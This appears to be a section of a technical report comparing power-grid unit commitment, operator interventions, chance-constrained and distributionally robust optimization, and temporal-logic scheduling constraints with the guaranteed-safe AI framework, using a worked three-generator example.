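MISO's single-failure test and the network constraints it returns to the solver both use the linear DC approximation from the background section. On a line with negligible losses, the full AC equations give the flow as *V*₁*V*₂ sin(*θ*)/*X*, where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the voltages at the two ends, *θ* is their phase angle difference, and *X* is the line's reactance, or opposition to alternating current. The linear model sets both voltages to their nominal value of 1 and replaces sin(*θ*) with *θ*, which leaves *θ*/*X*. If both voltages fell to 0.95, the line would carry about 10% less power at the same angle, but the linear model would give the same flow.

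The linear model also has no variable for reactive power, which moves back and forth between generators and equipment without delivering energy. Generators must supply or absorb it to keep voltages within limits. Suppose that, at a demand of 115 MW, the town's voltage would be too low unless B was running. The solver would correctly prove that A and C are the cheapest pair in the model, at £4,150, but the operator would have to run B, raising the cost to at least £4,250.

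*GO Competition Challenge 3* (2024), an analysis of a contest for grid-optimization software, explains that the AC equations would turn unit commitment into a mixed-integer nonlinear program. Such a program can have many local minima, which are plans that no small change improves even though a better plan exists elsewhere. A solver can't use the linear bounds described in the previous section to rule out a better plan.

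The algorithm in *Managing Power Balance and Reserve Feasibility in the AC Unit Commitment Problem* (2024) found AC-feasible schedules for large cases within the two hours that day-ahead markets typically allow. A simpler strategy that prioritized reserves produced schedules that violated the AC equations.

Tight bounds are available only for smaller networks. *Warm-Startable Progressive Integrality Outer-Inner Approximation for AC Unit Commitment with Conic Formulation* (2026) computes a plan and a bound, using a conic model that is closer to the AC equations than the linear one. Its test networks have 200 and 500 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), while MISO's network has about 45,000.

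In Physics Today's *Models poised to boost grid efficiency*, Richard O'Neill of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) argues that operators save more money as their models get closer to the physics of the grid. An AI method would go beyond current practice if it found AC-feasible schedules at MISO's scale, with a useful bound. Reproducing the linear model's answer faster would still leave operators to handle the voltage problem.

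### How often operators overrule the optimizer

Operators intervene both before and after the solver runs. In Texas, under ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 1192* (2025), staff consider whether to delay an hourly commitment run when its data look wrong. They can also ask an engineer to replace the measured values by hand, with a warning that this could skew the results.

According to California ISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), every grid operator of its type lets staff adjust the inputs and outputs of its market models. In California, operators can issue an "exceptional dispatch", an instruction to start a unit or change its output, when the optimizer's result may not resolve a reliability problem. These instructions accounted for 0.41% of the energy used in 2025, up from 0.34% in 2024. More than half of this energy came from units that operators had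 switched on and held at minimum output, largely to support voltage, which the market model does not fully represent. The extra cost was about $8.4 million, or 0.1% of the area's wholesale electricity cost.

The energy share understates the operators' influence, because they also change the demand forecast that the optimizer uses. Between 6 and 7 p.m. in 2025, they raised the forecast in the 15-minute market by an average of about 1,400 MW to create a margin for error. The solver therefore found a good schedule for more demand than was originally forecast. Operators can also block the results before they reach the market, for example when a sensor has failed or the model represents a pumped-storage plant incorrectly. The number of dispatch intervals they blocked rose by about a third in 2025.

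The forecast adjustments have since almost disappeared. *Market performance update* (Bautista Alderete, 2026) reports that, under a pilot programme to minimize them, operators adjusted the demand forecast only 1.3% of the time in January 2026, down from 28% in January 2025. The average adjustment during the evening peak fell from 1,260 MW to 52 MW. The winter was mild, so the pilot has not yet shown how operators would behave under stress. Still, the size of the drop suggests that much of the earlier margin was due to policy, which California changed without a new solver.

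Other US operators disclose their interventions less directly. FERC requires monthly reports on uplift and on operator-initiated commitments, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Orders RTOs to Shine Light on Uplift Data*. MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not* reports that uplift at PJM rose from $268.6 million in 2024 to $764.5 million in 2025. PJM (2025) has said that high uplift can indicate reliability measures that market prices do not fully cover. Uplift is an imperfect measure of intervention, however, because unit B needed £500 of it in a plan that no operator had changed.

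In Great Britain, generators instead schedule themselves, and the National Energy System Operator (NESO) corrects the balance close to real time. NESO's control room took over 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, according to Dyke, in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*. The "skip rate", which measures how often NESO passes over the cheapest available action, fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December.

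Skips often have causes other than human override, though. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* analyzed 25 possible causes and found that individual operators' decisions had only a weak effect. Reserve services, the allocation of actions between zones and the way NESO calculated the rate had stronger effects. For example, a unit holding back capacity to stabilize the grid's frequency can appear to have been skipped. At NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum 28 January 2026* (2026), staff estimated that the rate could not fall below about 21%.

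Grid operators in Britain and New York are moving some of these corrections into software. NESO planned to introduce a tool in April 2026 in which engineers set the limit on a congested part of the network and an optimizer chooses the units, according to Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026*. A July 2026 conference programme (FERC, 2026) describes a tool that New York's grid operator is developing to choose which extra units to commit after the day-ahead market has closed. Better software has not solved every problem. Batteries offered NESO more than twice as much energy in summer 2026 as a year earlier, but Modo Energy found that NESO accepted almost the same amount.

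### Delivery routes and airline crews

Parcel companies often plan routes without a bound on how far they are from optimal. UPS gives its US drivers a daily route from ORION, which uses a metaheuristic, a search method that repeatedly alters a route and keeps promising changes. UPS said in 2017 that there were 55,000 of these drivers, that ORION cost over $295 million to build and deploy, and that it expected the system to save $300 million to $400 million a year.

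The number of possible routes explains the choice of method. A driver with only 20 stops could visit them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and UPS needs tens of thousands of routes every morning. ORION can check that a route includes every stop and meets the promised delivery times, but it does not prove how much shorter the best route would be. The savings are relative to drivers' previous routes. An AI system could therefore compete with ORION simply by finding shorter feasible routes, and UPS could verify the improvement by adding up the distances.

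Airlines more often use methods that provide a bound. Air New Zealand and researchers at the University of Auckland developed a series of crew-scheduling systems between 1986 and 1999, and in 2001 they reported savings of about NZ$15.7 million a year. Part of the task is choosing tours of duty, which are sequences of flights and rest periods that a crew can legally work. The chosen tours must give every flight a crew at the lowest total cost. Each possible tour becomes a 0-or-1 variable in a mixed-integer program.

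Suppose there are three flights, a tour covering any two of them costs £1,000, and a tour covering one costs £800. The best schedule uses one tour of each kind and costs £1,800. The linear relaxation, which allows fractions of tours, would use half of each two-flight tour and cost £1,500, so a planner with the £1,800 schedule would know that no alternative could save more than £300. Branching would then close this gap by proving that the £1,800 schedule is optimal.

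Real airlines have too many possible tours to list, so solvers generate them as needed. The bound then holds for all legal tours only if the solver has shown that no missing tour would lower the cost of the relaxation. A planner who stops generating tours early still has a feasible schedule, but the reported gap compares it only with schedules made from the tours already generated.

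## Guarantees under uncertainty: chance constraints and distributional robustness

So far, we have assumed that the operator knows demand exactly. In practice, the operator has to commit generators before knowing demand or wind output, so even a plan with a gap of zero can leave the grid short. Guaranteed-safe AI deals with this by bounding the probability of harm. Operations research has used constraints of the form "the probability of harm is at most *p*" since the 1950s.

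Suppose demand on the three generators has a mean of 150 MW and a standard deviation of 20 MW. The operator decides a day ahead which units to switch on, and sets their outputs once demand is known, so a shortage occurs only if demand exceeds the total capacity of the units that are on. A and B together can supply 200 MW, C with either of them 160 MW, and all three 260 MW.

### A limit on the probability of a shortage

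A chance constraint is one that a plan may violate with at most a stated probability. In *Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Cooper (1959) set out the approach for planning over time. They sought rules for a sequence of decisions that are closer to a policy in guaranteed-safe AI than to a single fixed plan.

Let *D* be demand and *K* the total capacity switched on. With a 5% limit, the constraint is P(*D* > *K*) ≤ 0.05. If demand follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), it reduces to ordinary arithmetic:

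> P(*D* ≤ *K*) ≥ 0.95
>
> Φ((*K* − 150)/20) ≥ 0.95, where Φ(*u*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most *u*
>
> *K* ≥ 150 + 1.645 × 20 = 182.9, because Φ(1.645) = 0.95

In the mathematical program, this becomes 100*x* + 100*y* + 60*z* ≥ 182.9. This constraint is linear, so a solver can use the same bounds and certificates as before. A and B satisfy it with 200 MW. Because generators come in fixed sizes, they provide more than the required capacity, and the actual probability of a shortage is only 0.6%. They would also meet a 1% limit, which requires 196.5 MW.

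The same method can limit the risk for each generator and power line. *Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow Using Constraint-Informed Statistical Estimation* (Yi, Maldonado and Subramanyam, 2025) assigns each generator a share of any forecast error. If A had to absorb half of every error in demand, its output would vary with a standard deviation of 10 MW. The operator could then schedule A at no more than 100 − 16.4 = 83.6 MW, and moving the other 16.4 MW to B would cost about £490. The optimizer can choose the shares along with the outputs, and here it would assign the whole error to B. With many wind farms and lines, the safety margins involve square roots of quadratic expressions, so the problem becomes a second-order cone program, which commercial solvers can still handle.

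A limit on the average violation is weaker than a chance constraint. Limiting the average shortage to 1 MW, for example, would still allow a 50 MW shortage on one day in fifty. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) makes the same distinction for controllers that manage electric cars and household power, where the usual constraint limits only the expected total of violations.

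### One hour or the whole day

An operator who applies the 5% limit to each hour of the day has 24 individual chance constraints. A joint chance constraint instead limits the probability of a shortage at any time during the day. If demand has the same distribution in every hour and the hourly errors are independent, A and B have a 13.9% chance of falling short at least once. If the same error persists all day, the chance is still 0.6%. The operator therefore needs to know how the errors are related, which is harder to estimate than their size.

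A cautious solution is to divide the 5% among the hours, giving each about 0.21%. The probability of at least one shortage cannot exceed the sum of the hourly probabilities, so the joint limit holds however the errors are related. The required capacity rises to 207.3 MW, and the operator has to switch on C as well.

*Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) showed that, under certain conditions, a problem with joint constraints can be rewritten as a deterministic nonlinear program. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Look-Ahead Economic Dispatch* (2020) criticizes later power-system studies for using individual constraints, which it says are less robust than joint ones. It also warns against replacing a limit with a penalty in the cost function, since the cheapest plan may violate the limit and incur the penalty.

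### Learning the margin from past days

The Gaussian rule requires a distribution, but a planner usually has only records of past demand. If the planner chooses the capacity that would have been enough on 95% of past days, the true risk of a shortfall will exceed 5% roughly half the time, because those days are only a random sample. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) discusses a related problem called the optimizer's curse, in which a decision tuned to one dataset performs worse on new data.

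The scenario approach, which Calafiore, Campi and Garatti developed from the mid-2000s onwards, asks for more. It treats each of *N* past observations as a constraint and finds the cheapest plan that satisfies all of them. If the only choice is the capacity *K*, the answer is the highest demand on record. This capacity carries a risk above ε only if all *N* observations missed the highest ε of the distribution, and the probability of that is (1 − ε)^*N*. For a problem with *d* variables, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that

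> P(risk of the chosen plan > ε) ≤ Σ C(*N*, *i*) ε^*i* (1 − ε)^(*N* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *d* − 1,

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* observations from *N*. The guarantee involves two probabilities. The risk ε is the chance of a shortage on a new day, and the left-hand side is the chance that an unlucky sample led to a plan with a higher risk.

If the planner accepts a one in 100,000 chance of an unlucky sample, a 5% limit with one variable requires 225 days of data and a 1% limit requires 1,146. With ten variables, the figures are 581 and 2,942. The bound holds for any distribution, but it assumes that the observations are independent draws from the same distribution that will produce future demand. This makes strict limits difficult to support. The 1% limit with ten variables requires about eight years of data, and demand on a real grid is unlikely to keep the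 same distribution for that long.

The scenario approach can also be expensive. If demand is Gaussian, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of 225 days exceeds 200 MW, and the planner would then have to switch on C. Calafiore (2010), in *Random Convex Programs*, showed how a planner with more data can discard some of the worst observations and still have a guarantee. With 581 days, for instance, the planner could discard the nine highest demands and plan for the tenth, typically about 192 MW, which A and B could meet. Unlike the earlier proof, Calafiore's bounds also cover samples that leave no feasible plan, such as any with a day above 260 MW.

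These theorems require a convex problem, and on/off choices are not convex. In the example, the planner can avoid this by finding *K* first and then choosing the units. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) uses a more general theory that allows decisions from any set. The decision rule must meet three conditions: the order of the data must not matter, new data that the decision already handles must leave it unchanged, and new data that it cannot handle must change it. The bound then depends on the smallest number of observations that would have produced the same decision on their own.

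The paper's main contribution is a risk bound for properties that the planner did not design for. For example, an operator could choose a plan to avoid shortages, then use the same data to bound the probability that spare capacity falls below 10 MW. This check would ordinarily need separate test data. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) extends the theory to several requirements at once, each with its own risk bound. A planner can therefore already get distribution-free guarantees for fairly varied specifications, provided that the data are representative.

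### Guarding against a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimization treats the probability distribution as uncertain. The planner specifies a set of distributions to guard against, called the ambiguity set, and chooses the decision whose worst-case performance over that set is best. Kuhn and colleagues trace the method to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf, who chose stock levels knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

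An ambiguity set defined by a mean and a variance includes bell curves, lopsided curves and distributions with several peaks. For the generators, a short argument covers them all. Let *s* be the margin above 150 MW, and let *t* be any positive number:

> P(*D* − 150 ≥ *s*) ≤ (20² + *t*²)/(*s* + *t*)², because (*D* − 150 + *t*)² has an average of 20² + *t*² and is at least (*s* + *t*)² whenever *D* − 150 ≥ *s*
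>
> Choosing *t* = 20²/*s* gives the lowest bound, 20²/(20² + *s*²)

This is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. For a 5% limit, *s* must be at least 20 × √19 = 87.2 MW. The table compares the result with the Gaussian rule.

| Assumption about demand | Capacity for 5% risk | Capacity for 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 150, standard deviation 20 | 182.9 MW (A and B) | 196.5 MW (A and B) |
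| Any distribution with that mean and standard deviation | 237.2 MW (all three) | 349.0 MW (no plan) |

At a 5% risk limit, dropping the Gaussian assumption adds only the £100 cost of switching on C, plus the cost of running C if demand exceeds 200 MW. At a 1% limit, the operator would need more capacity than exists. Even with all three units on, the inequality guarantees only that the risk is at most 3.2%.

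The distribution that forces this caution is odd, with demand at 145.4 MW on 19 days out of 20 and 237.2 MW on the other. Kuhn and colleagues point out that ambiguity sets based on moments, such as the mean and variance, always include implausible distributions that ample data could rule out. *Safety-First Rules under Chance-Constrained Linear Programming* took a similarly cautious approach in 1969, applying Chebyshev-type inequalities to chance constraints.

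Another type of ambiguity set contains every distribution close to the recorded data. A common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, which for demand is the smallest average change in megawatts needed to turn one distribution into the other. If every day's demand were 1 MW higher, the distribution would move by a distance of 1 MW. A Wasserstein ball contains all distributions within a chosen distance, or radius, of the data. These distributions can include levels of demand that have never occurred, so the set allows for a future that differs from the past.

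If the past data matched the Gaussian curve perfectly, the 5% limit would hold for every distribution within a radius of about 0.48 MW with A and B on, and 3.4 MW with all three on. These radii are small because the worst case concentrates the whole change where it does most harm. With A and B on, raising the highest 5% of days to the 200 MW limit takes an average of about 9.5 MW on those days, which is only 0.48 MW averaged over all days.

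The radius should be large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) gives a formula for a radius at which the ball does so with probability at least 1 − β. The worst expected cost in the ball is then an upper bound on the true expected cost, with the same confidence. Similarly, if a chance constraint holds for every distribution in the ball, it holds for the true one whenever the ball contains it.

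This finite-sample guarantee has two main assumptions. The observations must be independent draws from the distribution that will produce the future outcome, and extreme values must become rare at an exponential rate. The second assumption always holds for quantities with a fixed range, such as a wind farm's output. Halving the radius takes about four times as much data with one uncertain quantity, but about 1,000 times as much with ten.

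Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider their formula too cautious in practice and recommend choosing the radius by repeatedly testing it on parts of the data. The resulting plans may be better, but the theorem does not cover a radius chosen this way. They also call their upper limit on cost a "certificate". It differs from a solver's certificate because no program can confirm from the numbers alone that future demand will follow the same distribution.

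Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also showed that finding the worst expected cost in a Wasserstein ball often reduces to a linear program. Joint chance constraints are harder. In *A two-step approach to Wasserstein distributionally robust chance- and security-constrained dispatch*, Maghami, Ursavas and Cherukuri (2022) consider a grid that must withstand both uncertain renewable output and equipment failures. Solving their problem exactly would take too much computation, so they first find a region that contains enough of the probability under every distribution in the ball, then require the plan to work throughout that region. For the three generators, this would mean finding a range of demand and choosing units that can meet any demand within it.

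### Violation rates on new data

Yi and colleagues tested how well chance constraints hold when the assumed distribution is wrong. They used a standard 118-bus test network, replaced ten of its 19 generators with wind units, and set a 5% limit on the probability of violation for every generator and line. They fitted a distribution to 80% of the forecast errors, solved the problem, and used the other 20% to find the constraint violated most often.

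With Gaussian errors, even the most frequently violated constraint had a violation rate below the 5% limit. The next test used errors from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often. The usual approach fits one distribution to the errors of all the wind units together, and its worst violation rate in this test was about 20%. The new method first calculates the combined error that affects each constraint, then fits a distribution to that error. This reduced the worst rate to just under 10%, still about twice the limit.

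The third test used 15 days of wind data from the European power exchange Nord Pool. The new method again did better than the usual one, but its violation rate was higher than in the Cauchy test. The data were skewed and contained only 1,440 readings. The fitting data and the test data came from the same 15 days, so the test did not measure the effect of a change in season.

On a Polish network with 2,746 buses and 50 wind units, the usual approach produced a model with no feasible solution in all ten runs. The new method finished in under nine minutes, with a violation rate similar to that on the smaller network. Both networks are test systems, so the results don't show how either method would perform in a working electricity market.

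A distributionally robust method would not necessarily have solved the problem with extreme errors. A Cauchy distribution has no finite variance, so it lies outside every ambiguity set defined by a mean and a variance. It also violates the Wasserstein guarantee's assumption that extremes are rare. Real wind output has physical limits and therefore a finite variance, but an estimate of that variance from a short record can be far too low. In synthetic tests from *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026), average violation rates stayed below their targets, and the objective value rose as the required probability increased. Such tests confirm that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but the Nord Pool result is more relevant to an operator.

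The comparison with practice should also include the margins that operators add by hand. California's adjustments to its evening demand forecast served much the same purpose as a chance constraint, but they had no stated probability to compare with the results.

### Ambiguity sets and world models

Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. In Bayesian uncertainty, probabilities express degrees of belief and change as evidence arrives, while Knightian uncertainty has no reliable probabilities.

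The difference can change a decision. Suppose a factory near the three generators may start up tomorrow and add 30 MW to average demand. If it does, A and B alone have a 15.9% chance of falling short. An operator who puts the chance of a start-up at 10% would calculate an overall risk of 2.1%, below the 5% limit, and leave C off. An operator with no basis for a probability would require the limit to hold whether or not the factory starts up. That takes 212.9 MW, so C would have to run.

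An ambiguity set is the same kind of object as a credal set, the set of distributions that a world model can return in the guaranteed-safe framework of Dalrymple and colleagues. The Chebyshev plan for the three generators therefore already fits that framework. The world model contains every distribution with a mean of 150 MW and a standard deviation of 20 MW, and the specification allows a shortage probability of at most 5%. The inequality acts as the verifier, and the policy is to switch on all three units.

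The match extends to decision theory, where guaranteed-safe AI has adopted an established idea. Kuhn and colleagues link distributionally robust optimization to the distinction that Knight and John Maynard Keynes drew in 1921 between known and unknown probabilities. They also link it to a later theory in which people choose the option whose worst-case expected value is highest.

One remaining difference is that a guaranteed-safe world model returns a separate set for each state and action, and the guarantee has to cover a whole sequence of actions. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues concentrates on single decisions, although researchers have also studied problems with several stages. Ambiguity sets can also depend on the decision. *Joint Planning and Operations of Wind Power under Decision-dependent Uncertainty* (2025) limits the probability of overloaded lines when the planner's own choices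 affect the uncertainty. The home-energy study mentioned above applies a distributionally robust chance constraint to a policy that acts over several days. Operations research has therefore begun to handle sequences of actions and decision-dependent sets, but usually for a few well-defined quantities.

Human behaviour is harder to include. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person with a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check all of them. The factory above is a simple case with two possibilities. A realistic set might include traders changing their bids in response to the operator's policy, and the worst case could be so bad that no useful plan would pass.

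The largest difference is scope. Guaranteed-safe AI requires the world model to include every potential effect relevant to the safety specification, while an ambiguity set covers only the quantities the modeller has identified as uncertain. Widening the range of possible demand, for example, would not protect the three-generator plan against a voltage problem. Modellers can use ambiguity sets to express doubt about a model's numbers, but someone still has to decide what the model should contain. If AI adds something here, it is more likely to do so by building and updating larger models than by providing a new kind of probability guarantee.

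### When the data stop being representative

Suppose a data centre opens and adds 25 MW to average demand, but the operator still plans with the old records. The Gaussian rule would again select A and B, and the solver would again report a correct optimum. The actual chance of a shortage would be 10.6%, more than twice the limit. The scenario approach would have the same problem if the operator had used 581 days and discarded the nine highest.

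The Chebyshev plan would do better, because it has all three units on. If demand is still Gaussian, a shortage would be extremely unlikely. The formal guarantee would still fail, because the inequality would only bound the risk at 5.2%. The new distribution would also be 25 MW from the old one, far outside the Wasserstein ball's 3.4 MW radius. The spare capacity protects the grid, but the theorem no longer guarantees how much. Methods that use data more efficiently leave less spare capacity, so they are more exposed to a change in the demand distribution.

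Similar limits apply to conformal prediction, which puts error margins around forecasts, and to many probabilistic certificates for neural networks. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that designers should assume conditions will change, partly because powerful AI systems will themselves create new situations. In their example, a million miles without an accident is good evidence that self-driving cars are safe only while other drivers behave as before, and those drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to the cars.

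Monitoring can help, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the relevant parts of a world model to be checkable while the system runs. Waiting for shortages at the data centre would be slow, because the operator would expect 1.5 in 30 days at a risk of 5% and about three at the new risk, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Demand gives a much clearer signal. If the days are independent, average demand over a week has a standard deviation of about 7.6 MW, so an increase of 25 MW would stand out within a week.

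Changes that affect only extreme days are much harder to detect. Suppose heatwaves become more common and raise the probability of demand above 200 MW from 0.6% to 3%, with almost no effect on the average. After two months, there would still be a 16% chance that no such day had occurred. One such day would be only weak evidence of a change, because the old distribution would produce at least one in two months about 31% of the time.

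Some changes appear in documents before they appear in the data. Past demand does not reflect a data centre that has not opened, but its grid connection agreement would state the expected load. An operator who used the agreement to raise the estimated mean to 175 MW would need 207.9 MW under the Gaussian rule and would switch on C before the first shortage.

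## Rules about time written as mixed-integer constraints

A chance constraint limits how often a shortage happens, but operators also care about the order and timing of events. They may tolerate losing spare capacity for an hour, but not for a whole evening. Nora Ammann, in the May 2026 revision of Dalrymple's programme thesis, asks for specifications in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about time. Schedulers have written timing rules as constraints for decades, so only part of this would be new to them.

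### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines statements that are true or false at each step, such as "unit B is on", using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. "Always *p*" means *p* holds at every step from now on, and "eventually *p*" means *p* holds at one or more of those steps. "*p* until *q*" means that *q* holds at some point and *p* holds at every step before that, as in "unit C stays on until unit B is running".

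Signal temporal logic (STL) starts from measured quantities. Its basic statement, a predicate, compares a quantity with a threshold, and its operators have time windows. Suppose an operator wants this rule: "whenever reserve falls below 40 MW, it recovers within three steps". Reserve here is the capacity of the running units minus demand, and each step is an hour. In STL, the rule is:

> always (if reserve < 40, then eventually, within 1 to 3 steps, reserve ≥ 40)

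In other words, any four consecutive hours must include at least one with a reserve of 40 MW or more.

STL also has a robustness score, which measures how strongly a plan meets or breaks a rule. The score is positive if the rule holds and negative if it fails.

| Expression | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| Reserve ≥ 40 | Reserve minus 40 |
| *p* and *q* | The lower of the two scores |
| *p* or *q* | The higher of the two scores |
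| Always *p* | The lowest score of *p* in the window |
| Eventually *p* | The highest score of *p* in the window |
| *p* until *q* | For each possible time of *q*, the lower of *q*'s score then and *p*'s lowest score up to then; the highest of these results |

If reserve over six hours is 55, 38, 30, 35, 46 and 52 MW, the highest values in the three four-hour windows are 55, 46 and 52. The lowest of these is 46, so the score is 6 MW. If the fifth value were 39 instead of 46, the score would be −1 MW. The score is in megawatts, so it does not measure how late a recovery is. It is also hard to interpret when one rule combines megawatts with another unit, such as hertz.

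### From a sentence to constraints

Researchers combined temporal logic with mixed-integer programming well before guaranteed-safe AI. *Optimal Control of Mixed Logical Dynamical Systems with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Karaman, Sanfelice and Frazzoli) used mathematical programming to control systems under LTL rules. *Optimization-based Trajectory Generation with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wolff, Topcu and Murray, 2014) showed how to encode any LTL formula with a number of variables that grows only in proportion to the plan's length. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) describes the equivalent for STL, which Raman, Donzé and colleagues first published in 2014.

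Their method builds the reserve rule from the inside out. Let *r*ₜ be the reserve in hour *t*, which lies between 0 and 260 MW for the three generators. The first step gives the predicate a 0-or-1 variable *p*ₜ for each hour:

> *r*ₜ ≥ 40 − *M*(1 − *p*ₜ)
>
> *r*ₜ ≤ 40 − ε + *Mp*ₜ

Here ε is a tiny margin and *M* is a number large enough to switch a constraint off, such as 260. If *p*ₜ is 1, the first line requires a reserve of at least 40 MW and the second has no effect. If *p*ₜ is 0, the second line requires a reserve below 40 MW and the first has no effect. Modellers call these big-M constraints.

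Next, *q*ₜ records whether reserve recovers in the following three hours. It equals 1 if at least one of the three predicates does:

> *q*ₜ ≥ *p*ₜ₊₁, *q*ₜ ≥ *p*ₜ₊₂, *q*ₜ ≥ *p*ₜ₊₃
>
> *q*ₜ ≤ *p*ₜ₊₁ + *p*ₜ₊₂ + *p*ₜ₊₃

The "if … then" part means that either reserve is already sufficient or it recovers, so *w*ₜ is another "or":

> *w*ₜ ≥ *p*ₜ, *w*ₜ ≥ *q*ₜ, *w*ₜ ≤ *p*ₜ + *q*ₜ

Finally, "always" is an "and" over all the hours checked. In a 24-hour plan there are 21 of these, because the last three would need information about the next day:

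> *v* ≤ *w*ₜ for every hour checked, and *v* ≥ 1 − 21 + the sum of all *w*ₜ
>
> *v* = 1

The variables *q*ₜ, *w*ₜ and *v* can be continuous between 0 and 1, because the constraints force them to whole values once every *p*ₜ is whole. The rule therefore adds 24 binary variables, one for each hour.

For this rule, the whole construction reduces to two lines:

> *p*ₜ + *p*ₜ₊₁ + *p*ₜ₊₂ + *p*ₜ₊₃ ≥ 1 for *t* = 1 to 21
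>
> *r*ₜ ≥ 40*p*ₜ for *t* = 1 to 24

The upper limit on *r*ₜ is unnecessary, because marking a good hour as a low one only makes the rule harder to satisfy. Since reserve is never negative, an *M* of 40 is also enough. An experienced modeller would probably write these two lines directly. The general method is useful because a program can apply it to any formula, including ones too complicated to simplify by hand. Raman and colleagues say that earlier work on aircraft power systems translated such rules manually, a process they describe as cumbersome and specific to each problem.

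Suppose demand is 170 MW all day. Without C, only A and B together can meet it, and they leave a reserve of 30 MW. The new constraints therefore force C on for at least one hour in every four. The linear relaxation does not enforce this, because it allows each *p*ₜ to be a quarter, and a steady reserve of 10 MW then satisfies both constraints. The solver has to branch to establish that C is necessary.

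### Timing rules that schedulers already use

A minimum running time is a temporal-logic rule under another name. "Once unit B starts, it stays on for four hours" means "always, if B was off and is now on, then B is on throughout the next three hours". With *y*ₜ as B's on/off variable in hour *t*, the constraint is:

> *y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ ≤ *y*ₜ₊ₖ for *k* = 1, 2 and 3

The left side is 1 only when B starts, and B must then be on in each of the next three hours. The rule needs no new binaries and no big-M constant, because unit commitment already has a binary on/off variable for every unit and hour.

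Some rules need no integer variables. Raman and colleagues prove that if a formula uses only "always" and "and" with linear thresholds, adding it to a linear program leaves it a linear program. For example, "reserve is always at least 40 MW" adds one linear constraint per hour.

Karaman and Frazzoli's *Vehicle Routing Problem with Metric Temporal Logic Specifications* (2008) generalizes the standard routing problem in which vehicles must reach customers within set time windows. Their version can also require that a parcel collected from one customer reach another within a fixed time, or that a vehicle visit either of two suppliers. Each event has one binary variable for whether it ever happens and one continuous variable for when. This avoids a binary for every time step, but the temporal operators can apply only to simple statements, so the formulation cannot express the reserve rule.

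Some common constraints are awkward to write in temporal logic. For example, MISO caps each unit's daily energy, but none of the operators in the table adds up a quantity over time, so a modeller would first have to define a running total as another variable.

Raman and colleagues tested a rule much like the reserve example on a simulated grid with several areas. Whenever an area's control error, a measure of the mismatch between scheduled and actual generation, exceeded 0.01, it had to fall below that level within a set time. Their controller met the rule with a 5-second limit and with a 10-second limit. The proof behind it assumes exact forecasts of every disturbance, which no grid operator has.

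### How solving time grows

In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. The standard encoding uses one binary for each predicate at each time step, so longer horizons and finer time steps both increase the number, as the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) notes. One reserve rule for the whole grid adds few binaries, but a similar rule for each of the 593 units in the 48-hour problem described earlier would add 28,464.

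Kurtz and Lin (2022), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, replaced the step-by-step choice in "eventually" with a binary code. To say that something happens at some point in 24 hours, the solver needs to identify one of 24 hours or "none", and five binary digits are enough. Their encoding uses no binaries for "and". They compared it with the standard one on a simulated robot, using Gurobi:

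| Task | Steps | Standard encoding (seconds) | Fewer binaries (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at one of two targets, then reach a goal | 25 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| | 50 | 749 | 13.3 |
| Visit one target from each of five pairs | 25 | 3.36 | 16.8 |
| | 50 | over 7,500 | 2,666 |
| Collect keys before passing through doors | 25 | 8.46 | 8.75 |
| | 50 | over 7,500 | 1,392 |

Doubling the horizon of the first task made the standard encoding over a thousand times slower. The new encoding was much faster at 50 steps but had little or no advantage at 25 steps, possibly because the standard encoding's extra binary variables help Gurobi simplify the problem before the search begins.

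This method would need 63 binaries for the reserve rule instead of 24, because the rule contains a separate "eventually" for each of the 21 hours checked, and each needs three binaries. Kurtz and Lin acknowledge that their encoding can be larger when a rule has few predicates and many nested choices. Their earlier paper, *A More Scalable Mixed-Integer Encoding for Metric Temporal Logic* (Kurtz and Lin, 2021), took the opposite approach and made the program larger to tighten its relaxation. This reduced computing times by up to several orders of magnitude for a robot on a grid of cells.

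Nesting alone is a poor predictor of solve time. Raman and colleagues tested a rule with one "eventually" nested inside another over 30 steps. Gurobi took 0.22 seconds with an encoding that only enforced the rule, but 238.6 seconds with one that also calculated the robustness score, which needs binary variables for every minimum and maximum. An "always eventually" rule, which has the same shape as the reserve rule, took well under a second with either encoding.

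Recent work has looked for alternatives to the standard encoding. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, gave 720 randomly generated robot-team problems to two mixed-integer solvers, Gurobi and SCIP, and to Z3, a solver for logical formulas. Gurobi finished 695, Z3 679 and SCIP 471. Z3 did relatively better on long horizons and worse with more robots. When the researchers blocked part of a planned route, Z3 usually found a new plan in less than half the original time, though Gurobi was still faster overall.

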